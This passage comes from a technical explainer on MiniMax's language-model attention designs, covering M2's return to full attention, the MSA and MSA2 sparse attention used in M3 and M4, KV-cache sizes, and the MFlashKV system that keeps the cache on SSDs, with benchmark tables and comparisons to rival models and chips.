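The savings also applied to reinforcement learning, where generating the model's attempts often takes most of the time. This let MiniMax raise the limit on M1's output from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. M1's score rose from 74.6 to 76.9 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 80.1 to 86.8 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On a test of telling apart similar items in a million-token text, the 40,000-token version scored 58.6, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 58.8, and the 80,000-token version scored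 slightly lower, at 56.2.

The design also made training harder. When MiniMax lengthened the training texts too quickly, parameter updates could suddenly become enormous. The company attributed this to the lightning layers' different decay rates, which make the early layers focus on nearby text. It instead lengthened the texts more gradually, in four stages starting at 32,000 tokens.

M1's scores also failed to improve at first during reinforcement learning, because the software that generated its answers and the software that trained it assigned noticeably different probabilities to the same tokens. MiniMax traced most of the mismatch to the output layer and fixed it by computing that layer with 32-bit numbers. Smaller, dense models with full attention had not had this problem.

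### Why M2 went back to full attention

M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers. So many developers asked about the change that MiniMax (2025) published an explanation on 30 October, three days after the launch. Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, wrote in a longer account, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, that the company was still working on more efficient forms of attention, but that none could yet reliably match full attention in a commercial product.

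The main problem was quality. During the development of MiniMax-01, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, to find where a report's author was born, a model must first identify the author and then look up that person.

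MiniMax developed substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun wrote that the company had not yet run the experiments to find out whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Harder tasks require far more computing power to produce a statistically meaningful result, and a change in the training data can reverse an earlier comparison. Neither Sun nor *The MiniMax-M2 Series* provides scores for the deficit, so outsiders cannot judge its size.

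In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason why hybrids might have such a weakness. They study a task with *L* look-ups in a row, which a model must complete in a single pass through its layers. A network with *L* + 1 full-attention layers can do this, but a hybrid with *L* − 1 cannot, even with an enormous number of linear layers in between, if the text is long enough relative to the model's size. The required length is far beyond anything practical. For a hybrid with one full-attention layer and heads like those of MiniMax-01, calculating with 16-bit numbers, the proof applies only to texts of more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ tokens. A model can also get around the limit by writing down its intermediate results, as reasoning models do. Ye and colleagues note that the task is theoretical and that its practical relevance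 needs testing.

Sun's other reason was the immaturity of the software. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but Sun listed three problems that stood in the way of that saving:

- Linear attention is more sensitive to low-precision numbers. Its summary is updated over and over, so rounding errors can carry forward, whereas an entry in the KV cache stays as it is.
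- Servers save work by prefix caching, which means storing the processed beginning of a conversation and reusing it for the next request. A KV cache can be cut off at any token where two requests diverge. A running summary has already mixed the tokens together, so the server has to save copies of it at suitable points.
- With speculative decoding, the software has to undo the effect of rejected draft tokens on the summary.

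Prefix caching is especially valuable for coding agents, which resend the same code and history at every step. MiniMax had adapted its own servers to use it with MiniMax-01, but widely used software offered little support for this. Sun considered all three problems solvable, and Raschka describes them as constraints of particular implementations, not inherent limits of efficient attention.

### The trials with sliding windows

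MiniMax tried to reduce the computation M2's attention required by using sliding windows in some layers or in some heads within a layer. It converted models already trained with full attention and trained them further on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It varied settings such as the proportion of full attention and the encoding of word order, but all the variants did worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the text. The first eight rows of the table show results from pre-training, and the others show results after the models had also trained on examples of good answers.

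| Benchmark | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| HELMET ICL (learning from examples) | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| RULER CWE, 32K tokens (finding the most common words) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER CWE, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER MQ, 128K tokens (finding several facts) | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| MTOB K-e (Kalamang to English) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
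| MTOB e-k (English to Kalamang) | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| XBench-ds (web research) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| τ²-Bench retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

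Standard tests such as MMLU would not have shown the damage. The common-word test shows it only at 128,000 tokens; at 32,000, both versions score 99. In MTOB, a model translates Kalamang, a language with very little material online, using a grammar book and sample translations supplied in the prompt. The sliding-window model lost 15 points or more on this test, which suggests that it had trouble using information spread across a long document.

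The results for agents are less clear. Full attention won five of the seven agent benchmarks, but sliding windows scored about five points higher on web research and retail customer service. One of full attention's wins was by 1.9 points on a set of 103 general assistant tasks, the equivalent of two tasks. According to MiniMax, sliding windows mainly hurt tasks longer than 32,000 tokens, which include many agent tasks.

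These trials support the decision not to use sliding windows in M2, but they provide no direct evidence against lightning attention. A sliding-window layer cannot access text outside its window, while a lightning layer keeps a compressed record of the whole text. In MiniMax's earlier experiment, the lightning hybrid easily outperformed sliding windows at retrieval. MiniMax has not published a comparison of lightning and full attention at M2's size.

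The conversion method may also have put sliding windows at a disadvantage. Sun reported that the attention heads that find and copy earlier text develop early in pre-training, and that later training can hardly change them. MiniMax tried to keep full attention in these heads but could not identify them all. A model trained with sliding windows from the start could arrange its heads differently. Sun recommended studying two model families that use sliding windows, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, and particularly how they handle long texts.

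### Developers who kept linear attention

Scholak (2025), a developer of hybrid models, replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* on the day MiniMax published its explanation. He agreed that the software was difficult to work with and that prefix caching can cancel out much of the saving. But he read MiniMax's position as "not yet" and argued that M2 was a poor fit for full attention in the long run. M2 has to keep its earlier reasoning throughout a conversation, so the text grows with each turn and every further step takes more computation.

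Scholak also pointed to a way of choosing which layers need full attention. For Jet-Nemotron, NVIDIA trained a network in which each layer could switch between several types of attention, then searched for the best combination. In a 36-layer model, only three layers kept full attention, and the model generated text 21 times as fast as a comparison model at 64,000 tokens. Scholak acknowledged that the model had 4 billion parameters and that nobody had shown the method worked at M2's size.

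Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a more direct challenge on the same day. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that a hybrid beat full attention on every task tested when both were trained with the same recipe. The hybrid's KV cache was up to 75% smaller, and it generated text up to six times as fast with a million-token context. Kimi Linear has three linear layers for each full-attention layer, compared with seven in MiniMax-01, and its linear layers have finer control over what they keep in their summaries and erase from them. The test model had 48 billion parameters, about a fifth of M2's total.

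Independent experiments suggest that both differences matter. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) trained 72 models with six types of linear attention and found that more full-attention layers clearly improved recall but barely changed general language performance. It recommends three to six linear layers per full-attention layer and designs that can selectively forget. MiniMax-01 had more linear layers per full-attention layer than that, and its lightning layers used a simpler form of forgetting. Its weaknesses may therefore come more from its particular design than from hybrid attention in general, although the models in the study had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

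Since then, other companies have used linear hybrids in models far larger than M2. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey by Alibaba researchers (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion. Both have three linear layers for each layer of attention that can look up individual tokens. They were among the 11 leading open-weight models that the survey examined in September 2026, so linear attention evidently doesn't prevent a large model from performing well. MiniMax itself gave up full attention in most layers of M3, seven months after M2, but it had those layers select parts of the stored text instead of going back to a running summary.

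## Sparse attention in M3 and M4

Like M2, M3 stores a key and a value for every token, but most of M3's layers read only a small fraction of them when processing a new token. MiniMax calls the method MiniMax Sparse Attention, or MSA. A first step that uses little compute estimates which stretches of the earlier text matter, and a second step computes exact attention over only those stretches. M4 uses a revised version called MSA2.

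### How MSA chooses what to read

MSA divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, so a million tokens fill 7,813 blocks. In the 109-billion-parameter model on which Lai and colleagues tested the method, each layer has 64 query heads in four groups. The 16 heads in a group share one key and one value per token. For each token, the layer works through four steps:

1. The index branch computes one extra query for each group and one extra key for the token, which all four groups share. Each has 128 numbers.
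2. It multiplies each group's index query by the index key of every token so far. The highest score in a block becomes the block's score.
3. Each group keeps the 16 blocks with the highest scores. The block that contains the current token always takes one of the 16 places.
4. The main branch computes softmax attention over the tokens in those blocks, of which there are at most 16 × 128 = 2,048.

At the end of a million-token text, each head therefore reads about 0.2% of the tokens.

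Scoring a block by its highest token score keeps a single important token from being averaged away. Suppose one block of four tokens has scores of 9, 0, 0 and 0, and another has scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3. Ranking by maximum puts the first block ahead, even though the second has a higher average. MoBA, an earlier sparse design, averages the keys in much larger blocks, so many irrelevant tokens can obscure one relevant token.

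Because the groups choose blocks separately, a layer can read the current block and 15 others per group, or up to 61 different blocks, for one token. Lai and colleagues plotted the choices and found that all groups favoured nearby text and the first block but picked different distant passages.

### Training the index branch

Picking the top 16 blocks is an all-or-nothing step. A slight change in a score usually leaves the selection as it was, so the error in predicting the next token cannot show the index branch how to improve. MiniMax instead trains the index branch to imitate the main branch. For each group, it averages the attention weights of the 16 heads into a target distribution P. A softmax turns the index scores for the same tokens into a second distribution, R, and training reduces the difference between them, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

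D = Σⱼ Pⱼ · ln(Pⱼ / Rⱼ)

If the main branch gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the index branch gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then D is 0.085. D is zero when both branches give the same weights.

In trials with a 10-billion-parameter model, this objective at first damaged the rest of the network. Scores on short texts gradually fell, and Lai and colleagues think training was simplifying the model's attention because simpler attention is easier to imitate. When they gave the objective more weight, training sometimes broke down within a few hundred steps. They solved both problems by using D to adjust only the index branch's parameters.

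The index branch also needs training before the model relies on its selections, because they are nearly random at first and attention patterns change quickly early in training. For the first 40 billion tokens, the 109-billion-parameter model used full attention while the index branch learned from the whole text. After the switch to sparse attention, D covers only the selected tokens, so a block that the index branch wrongly leaves out no longer produces a direct correction. The initial phase is therefore especially important for learning to find distant text.

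### What the selection still costs

Lai and colleagues give the number of operations that a layer needs for a text of N tokens:

Full attention: 2 · H · d · N²

MSA: g · d · N² + 4 · H · d · N · 2,048

H is the number of query heads (64), g is the number of groups (4), and d is the length of the query and key vectors (128 in both branches). The N² term in the MSA formula comes from the index branch, which still compares every token with every earlier one. With these sizes, the formulas give the following results.

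| Text length (tokens) | Saving over full attention | Index branch's share of the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | None | 3% |
| 32,768 | 6.4 times | 20% |
| 131,072 | 16 times | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 28.4 times | 89% |

MSA greatly reduces the computation that attention needs, by a factor of at most 32, but that computation still grows with the square of the text's length. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) arranges the index as a tree, so that the computation needed to search it grows more slowly than the square of the length.

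M3 uses MSA in 57 of its 60 layers and full attention in the other three, according to Tan and colleagues. At a million tokens and with the test model's head sizes, three full-attention layers need as much computation as 85 MSA layers, which is more than the other 57 combined, so MiniMax had a strong reason to keep their number low. M3 also starts with three layers that have no experts. If these are the full-attention layers, they let every token draw on the whole text before the selection begins, which is a plausible reason for keeping them. M4 has no full-attention layers.

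### How much faster M3 is

Reducing the number of operations does not always save time, because a chip may spend most of its time moving data. During prefill in the test model, loading the selected blocks for each token in turn gives the chip only about 16 operations per byte loaded. MiniMax's software instead loads each block once and gathers all the tokens that selected it, which raises the figure to about 85. But the chip then has to merge up to 16 partial results for every token and split the work on popular blocks, such as the first one, which nearly every token selects.

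In Lai and colleagues' tests at a million tokens on NVIDIA's H800 chips, MSA was 14.2 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 7.6 times as fast in decode. The timings include the index step, and both designs had the same heads.

The decode figure is close to what one would expect from memory traffic alone. For every earlier token, full attention reads four keys and four values of 128 numbers each, or 1,024 numbers in total. MSA reads one index key of 128 numbers per token, plus the few selected blocks. At a million tokens, full attention reads about 7.9 times as much as MSA.

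For M3 as a whole, MiniMax claims speed-ups of more than 9 times in prefill and more than 15 times in decode at a million tokens, with one-twentieth of the computation per token. The baseline is M2, according to the MiniMax model card. Besides sparsity, M3 differs from M2 in having over twice as many active parameters and storing about half as many keys and values. M2's larger store may explain why the decode gain is about double the one in the paper. M2's context window also ends at about 200,000 tokens, so at a million tokens the baseline is working at five times its intended length.

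### Comparisons with full attention

To test quality, Lai and colleagues trained one model with full attention and one with MSA, each on 3 trillion tokens. They produced a third by taking a full-attention model after 2.6 trillion tokens and training it with MSA for another 400 billion. The last two rows of the table show results after about 140 billion more tokens of training on long texts.

| Benchmark | Full attention | MSA from the start | Converted to MSA |
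|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 44.8 | 44.0 | 45.7 |
| VisualWebBench (web pages as images) | 55.6 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| EgoSchema (video) | 29.6 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| RULER, 8K tokens (long-text tasks) | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
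| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RULER, 128K tokens | 72.0 | – | 72.1 |
| HELMET, 128K tokens (long-text tasks) | 46.5 | – | 45.9 |

The model trained with MSA from the start beat full attention on 24 of the 30 benchmarks in the main comparison. The converted model did better than full attention on 14, worse on 15, and tied on one. Lai and colleagues suggest that a model trained with sparse attention from the start adapts its representations to it. But reading less of the input is unlikely to cause a 13-point gain on web pages, and some of these differences may be due to random variation between training runs. The results show no general drop in performance, but they are too noisy to rule out a small one.

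At 128,000 tokens, the averages are nearly equal, but the converted model gained 2.4 points on learning from examples in the text, lost 2.1 on finding and ranking relevant passages, and lost one point on tracing chains of variables. Lai and colleagues list the "residual long-context retrieval gap" as work still to do. The comparison stops at 128,000 tokens, an eighth of M3's context window.

An outside attempt to reproduce the method went much worse on long texts. In *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention*, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) converted OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to an MSA-style design. They tried four training routes and compared the results with full attention on RULER.

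| Text length (tokens) | Full attention | MSA-style conversion with the best 64K score |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 93.9 | 95.2 |
| 8K | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| 16K | 84.5 | 73.7 |
| 32K | 80.0 | 63.4 |
| 64K | 72.0 | 48.1 |

After an earlier training stage on shorter texts, the converted model had almost matched full attention in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with averages 0.2 points apart. The problem was limited to finding information in long texts.

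The experiment differs from MiniMax's in ways that could explain the failure. The best conversion trained on about 33 billion tokens, while MiniMax used 400 billion for the conversion and 140 billion for longer texts. Only eight of OLMo-3's 32 layers can attend more than 4,096 tokens back, so all long-range retrieval depended on those eight. Zhu and colleagues also had to choose the learning rates themselves because MiniMax had not published its own.

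The weak point may be training the index branch by imitation, at least when the training is short. The use of blocks does not seem to be the cause. Zhu and colleagues tested a different selector that also worked with blocks of 128 tokens and kept 16 of them plus the current one, but learned directly from next-token prediction. It scored 74.1 at 64,000 tokens, slightly above full attention.

### The four changes in MSA2

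For M4, MiniMax kept the two branches and the limit of 2,048 tokens but changed almost everything else.

| | MSA in the test model | MSA2 in M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Query heads | 64 | 128 |
| Numbers stored per token and layer | 1,024 | 256 |
| Tokens per block | 128 | 16 |
| Blocks chosen | 16 for each of four groups | 128 for all heads together |
| Index query heads | 4 | 16 |
| Index keys | One per token | One per four tokens |
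| Where the choice takes place | In the same layer | Two layers earlier |

M4's largest memory saving comes from having all 128 query heads in each layer share a single stored vector of 256 numbers per token, which serves as both key and value. The key uses all 256 numbers, including 64 that are rotated to encode the token's position, while the value uses only the other 192. If the value included the rotated numbers, the software would have to rotate the result back, which adds rounding errors in low-precision formats.

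For token *i*, Sᵢ is the set of tokens up to *i* that lie in the selected blocks. The output of head *h* is

o_h,i = Σⱼ a_h,i,j · vⱼ, with a_h,i,j = exp(q_h,i·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(q_h,i·kₘ / √d)

This is the standard attention formula, except that both sums run only over the tokens in Sᵢ. Because Sᵢ does not depend on *h*, all heads in a layer attend to the same 2,048 tokens, whereas M3 made a separate selection for each group.

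The smaller blocks partly make up for that. In MSA, the model has to read a whole 128-token block to get a relevant sentence of 20 tokens, and most of the rest may be useless. With blocks of 16, a layer can collect short passages from 128 places in the text. Lai and colleagues had found little difference between blocks of 32, 64 and 128 tokens, although the RULER score at 32,000 tokens fell from 66.1 to 65.3 to 64.6 as the blocks grew. MSA needed large blocks to use the chip efficiently. In MSA2, each vector the chip loads serves 128 heads instead of 16, so small blocks are less of a problem. At 8 bits per number, a 16-token block takes up 4,096 bytes, the size of one page on a solid-state drive. This suits M4, which keeps most of its cache on such drives.

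M4 compresses only the index keys, using learned weights to merge the keys of every four consecutive tokens into one. The main branch still reads the original vectors. The compressed keys take up a quarter of the space, but the index step needs about as much arithmetic per layer as in the test model because M4 has four times as many index query heads.

M4 also chooses each layer's blocks two layers in advance, so the system can fetch them while it computes the layers in between. The selection has to use a slightly older version of the token's vector, from before those layers have added to it.

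### The size of the cache

For each token, M4 stores 256 numbers in each of 68 layers, or 17,408 in total. At 8 bits each, that is 17.4 kilobytes per token and 17.4 gigabytes for a million tokens. The table shows the same calculation for the earlier models.

| | Numbers per token and layer | Layers with a KV cache | Cache for 1 million tokens at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | 2,048 | 10 | 20.5 GB |
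| M2 | 2,048 | 62 | 127.0 GB |
| M3 | 1,024 | 60 | 61.4 GB |
| M4 | 256 | 68 | 17.4 GB |

The M3 row assumes four keys and four values of 128 numbers each, as in the test model. This fits MiniMax's statement that M4's cache per token is a quarter the size of the previous version's. The reduction is exactly fourfold per layer, but M4 has more layers, so the whole cache shrinks by a factor of 3.5. The index keys add about 7.3 gigabytes for M3 and 2.2 gigabytes for M4, if the models also store them at 8 bits.

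These caches are smaller because more heads share the same keys and values. Sparse selection does not shrink them, since a later token may need any block and the system has to keep them all. The index keys also add to the total. M4 shares keys and values among so many heads that its cache is smaller than that of MiniMax-01, even though seven of every eight layers in MiniMax-01 had no growing cache.

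### Kernel speed and model speed

MiniMax's launch post for M4 reports that MSA2 increased throughput 4.48 times in prefill and 8 times in decode. According to the technical report, these figures compare how many operations per second the attention kernel performs with MSA2 and with MSA. The kernel is the software that computes attention on the chip over the blocks already selected, so the figures exclude computing the index scores and choosing the blocks. In training, the gain was 3.98 times in the forward pass and 1.54 times in the backward pass, which computes the parameter updates.

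MSA2's higher rate of operations does not necessarily mean a shorter running time, because MSA2 also has more to calculate. M4 has twice as many heads as the test model, and their vectors are longer, so it performs about 3.5 times as many operations for each selected token. If MiniMax's baseline had the test model's head sizes, the MSA2 kernel would finish about 2.3 times sooner than the baseline in decode and 1.3 times sooner in prefill.

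The index step takes a larger share of attention's computation as the text grows. For a token at the end of a million-token text, it takes roughly 70 billion operations across M4's layers, while attention over the selected blocks takes about 16 billion. The kernel figures cover only the second step, which is less than a fifth of attention's arithmetic at that length. Together, the two steps take about 86 billion operations, compared with about 7.8 trillion for full attention with the same heads. The active parameters require another 132 billion.

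### The designs of DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) uses the same two steps but selects individual tokens instead of blocks. All heads share one selection, and the model stores a compressed vector for each token. Zhipu's GLM models also use DSA. MiniMax said when it launched M3 that MSA divides the stored text more precisely than DSA and MoBA. MSA is more precise than MoBA, which uses large blocks, but DSA's selection of single tokens is finer than the selection in MSA or MSA2.

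Nanduru (2026), in *Flash-MSA*, an independent set of training kernels, points out that one advantage of MSA is that it works with grouped heads, so developers do not have to adopt DeepSeek's compressed vectors first. Nanduru also expected attention to be more expressive because each group makes its own selection. MiniMax gave up both features in M4, which uses one stored vector and one selection for all heads, as DeepSeek does. M4 still differs from DeepSeek mainly in its use of blocks, which make memory reads more regular.

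Zhu and colleagues group Alibaba's Qwen Sparse Attention with DSA and MSA because all three train a selector to match the attention scores of a full-attention model.

MiniMax's kernel tests also included CSA, the sparse attention of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. CSA reached 3.26 times MSA's rate in prefill and 6.30 times in decode, so MSA2's rate was higher than CSA's by 37% and 27% respectively. Each design kept its own head sizes, so these figures, too, compare operations per second, not the time a model takes to answer.

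### M2's objections, a year later

MiniMax had returned to full attention in M2 because of weaker multi-hop reasoning and immature software. Sparse attention avoids most of the software problems because it keeps an ordinary KV cache instead of a running summary. It still needed new kernels, and MiniMax published its own for MSA.

The evidence on quality is better for MSA than for the sliding windows MiniMax tried for M2. At 128,000 tokens, the combined score for two word-counting tasks fell by 1.35 points with MSA, while sliding windows had lowered M2's score on one of them by 18 points. Lai and colleagues also compared MSA with a sliding window that read the same number of tokens, and MSA predicted the text of agent tasks better throughout training.

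Lightning attention's weakness appeared only at a larger scale, and the same could happen with MSA. The model in the MSA comparison has less than half of M2's parameters and a twenty-fifth of M4's, and Lai and colleagues tested it before any reinforcement learning. For agent tasks, they measured how well it predicted existing transcripts, not whether it could complete the tasks. The comparison also doesn't cover MSA2's single selection for all heads or its choice of blocks two layers ahead.

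MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes using sparse attention beyond pre-training, in reinforcement learning for M4 with a million-token context window. This shows that the design is workable at full scale, but it doesn't measure what M4 may lose by attending to 2,048 tokens at a time. To measure that, MiniMax would have to train a comparable model with full attention, which would require the computation that sparse attention is meant to avoid.

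## Running M4 on chips with little fast memory

M4 keeps most of its KV cache on solid-state drives (SSDs) because the chips available to MiniMax have too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This memory sits next to the processor and delivers data many times faster than ordinary memory, so an AI chip normally holds the model's weights and the cache there. MiniMax said HBM capacity was a primary constraint on its use of computing power while it developed M4.

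The shortage has two causes. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to HBM itself. Chinese chips also have less HBM than American ones, and it is slower, according to *仅0.6%成本绕过HBM卡脖子 国产大模型MiniMax开源MFlashKV优化技术* (2026), a report from the technology news site 快科技.

When M4 came out, investors were worried that Chinese developers were short of computing power, as 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) noted. At the partner event on 6 December, Yan said the shortage was one of the company's main difficulties. He also said that MiniMax had rebuilt almost 80% of its infrastructure in a year, including its storage systems, according to 凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026).

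### Why memory runs out first

As an agent's session gets longer, M4 needs much more memory but only moderately more computation per token. By the end of a million-token text, attention has raised the computation per token by about 65%, while the cache has grown to almost 20 gigabytes, including the index keys. An agent that is waiting for a test to finish needs no computation, but the server still has to keep its cache or process the whole session again when the agent resumes.

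A chip fast enough to serve 16 users at once, about the number in MiniMax's test on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, would need 313 gigabytes for their caches and index keys if every user had filled the million-token window. NVIDIA's GB300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM per chip, and the 950DT has 144. Eight such sessions would not fit on a 950DT even if it held none of M4's weights.

### How MFlashKV uses the drives

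M4 reads only a small part of the cache for each token but may read any of the rest later. MiniMax's storage system, MFlashKV, therefore keeps the full history on SSDs, in the same machine or elsewhere on the network. The sizes below assume 8 bits per number.

| Data | Location | Size for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values of the whole session | SSD | 17.4 GB |
| Compressed index keys | HBM | About 2.2 GB |
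| First and most recent blocks | HBM | Small |
| Copies of older blocks that the model often reads | HBM | Depends on free space |

The index has to stay in fast memory because the model searches all of it for each new token. The first and most recent blocks stay there permanently.

MFlashKV loads blocks during decode, which MiniMax runs on different chips from prefill, according to 杨 (2026), in *MiniMax MFlashKV开源 已适配华为昇腾950DT*. MiniMax describes what happens once M4 has selected a layer's blocks, two layers ahead:

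1. MFlashKV checks which of these blocks are already in HBM and plans reads for the others.
2. The chip sends the read requests itself and continues computing the layers in between.
3. Attention starts once all the selected blocks have arrived.

The early selection is essential because a layer's own input does not exist until the previous layer has finished. Having the AI chip send the requests also helps, because the server's main processor could not easily handle so many small reads.

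In one of MiniMax's tests, M4 took a median of 14.2 milliseconds per token. If it wrote one token per pass, each of its 68 layers took about 0.21 milliseconds, and MFlashKV had about twice that, 0.42 milliseconds, to fetch a block. An SSD typically needs about 0.1 milliseconds for a small read, so a single request fits easily in that time.

The number of requests is a bigger problem. With 128 blocks in each of 68 layers, M4 uses 8,704 blocks per token, or about 36 megabytes. At the 1,589 tokens per second that MiniMax reports for a 950DT, each chip uses almost 14 million blocks, or 57 gigabytes, per second, far more than a single drive can deliver. The copies in HBM make the system practical. If they covered 90% of the selected blocks, the drives would have to supply only 5.7 gigabytes per second.

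M4 never computes attention with a selected block missing, so when a block arrives late, the layer waits for it. The delay does not change the answer. But servers usually process tokens for many users together, so one slow read can hold up a whole batch.

### What MiniMax gains and loses

MiniMax tested the system by replaying 768 sessions at once. With the cache on SSDs, throughput was 99.3% of its level with everything in HBM, and the median time per token was the same, according to TechNode's *MiniMax open-sources MFlashKV, shifting AI inference cache from HBM to SSDs* (2026). The median would not reveal occasional late reads, which may have caused noticeable pauses for some users, but frequent or long ones would have reduced throughput by more than 0.7%. MiniMax's launch claim that the system works "without introducing additional overhead" is therefore nearly right, at least for this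 test.

快科技 also reported that M4's output was 39% higher with SSDs than with HBM alone, and attributed this to the larger capacity. The two results are compatible if the first compares equal numbers of sessions and the second lets the SSD version handle more sessions. 杨 likewise attributes the benefit to more simultaneous requests, which raise the maximum output of the decode chips.

MiniMax estimates that storage costs $1.25 per gigabyte for SSDs and $220 for HBM, TechNode reported. At those prices, the cache for a million-token session takes up about $22 of SSD or $3,800 of HBM. The 99.4% saving applies only to storing the cache, which is one part of the cost of running M4. The HBM price is also somewhat notional, because the memory comes attached to the chip and a company that wants more of it has to buy more chips.

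The saving in HBM is also limited. The index is an eighth the size of the cache, so moving the cache to SSDs can reduce the HBM needed per session by a factor of nine at most. MFlashKV moves only the cache, and a larger model would still need more HBM for its weights. However, 黄 (2026) reported in *MiniMax开源MFlashKV* that Yan said SSD capacity could grow without limit and that MiniMax could in theory use the method to train an almost infinitely large language model.

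Other developers had already stored caches on SSDs. In May 2026, vLLM (2026), which develops a widely used program for running models, presented PegaFlow, a system it built with the cloud company Novita AI. PegaFlow spreads caches across a server's ordinary memory, the memory of other machines and SSDs, and lets several copies of a model share them. In one test, eight copies of a small Qwen model had 56% higher throughput when they shared a cache. MFlashKV goes further by fetching selected blocks for each layer while the model writes, which depends on the early selection built into M4.

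DeepSeek has worked on the same shortage by making the cache smaller. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a model with a million-token context window and a heavily compressed cache, which reduces the need for HBM and SSD capacity.

MiniMax published MFlashKV's code on 7 December under the permissive MIT licence, so outside developers can test the storage system before they have access to M4's weights. The code supports NVIDIA's chips and Huawei's Ascend platform.

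### The comparison with NVIDIA's GB300

In MiniMax's best-known hardware result for M4, each 950DT chip produced a total of 1,589 tokens per second while each user received 100 tokens per second. MiniMax says this is three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on the GB300, which implies about 530 tokens per second for Kimi. The 950DT has half the GB300's HBM capacity and bandwidth and 13% of its computing power.

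A server can trade speed per user for total output, so a full comparison needs a curve covering many speeds. When more users share a chip, each reading of the weights produces more tokens, but each user gets them more slowly. On MiniMax's chart, M4 on the 950DT falls below DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on the GB300 once each user receives more than about 130 tokens per second. The 950DT's slower memory is one likely reason. Another may be the drives, since two layers take only about 0.23 milliseconds at that speed.

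MiniMax's lead thus depends on both the competing model and the speed. The headline of Downing (2026), *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, compares M4 on Huawei's chip with rival models on NVIDIA's, and is more cautious than the threefold claim.

The result also doesn't show that the two chips are equally fast. 自由時報's *中國MiniMax推出2.74兆參數M4模型可降低對高頻寬記憶體依賴* (2026) points out that the test compares different combinations of model and hardware. Separating the effects of model and hardware would require running M4 on the GB300 or Kimi on the 950DT. MiniMax credits the advantage to M4's architecture, which is more plausible than 快科技's suggestion that its optimisations allow the 950 to compete with the GB300.

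According to 凤凰网, the test covers only decode. Decode usually depends more on how fast the memory supplies data than on computing power, so the 13% figure exaggerates the 950DT's disadvantage there. Computing power matters much more in prefill. MiniMax runs prefill on separate chips, so the decode figure doesn't reflect how many more chips it would need to process users' input. That could matter a great deal for an agent working through a large new codebase, but less for one that mostly resends cached text.

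MiniMax took the GB300 figures from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' benchmarking project, but the M4 figures are its own. InferenceX publishes results from public, repeatable test runs on pages such as SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks*. Some press coverage did not separate the two sources. For example, 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), a republished Xinhua Daily Telegraph article, credits the test data in general to SemiAnalysis.

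MiniMax's engineers could tune M4 for the 950DT, while the GB300 results reflect whatever software SemiAnalysis used. Differences in conversation length could also change the ratio considerably. Outsiders cannot reproduce the M4 result until MiniMax publishes the weights. Even an accurate figure per chip would not be enough to tell which system is cheaper to run, because that also depends on the price of the chips and the electricity they use.

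### Which chips did which work

MiniMax reports that it "hit the power wall on multiple chip platforms" in most stages of M4's development, including pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running the finished model). A chip at the power wall is drawing as much electricity as it is allowed to, which suggests that the software keeps it busy. MiniMax therefore used several kinds of chip, though not necessarily every kind in every stage.

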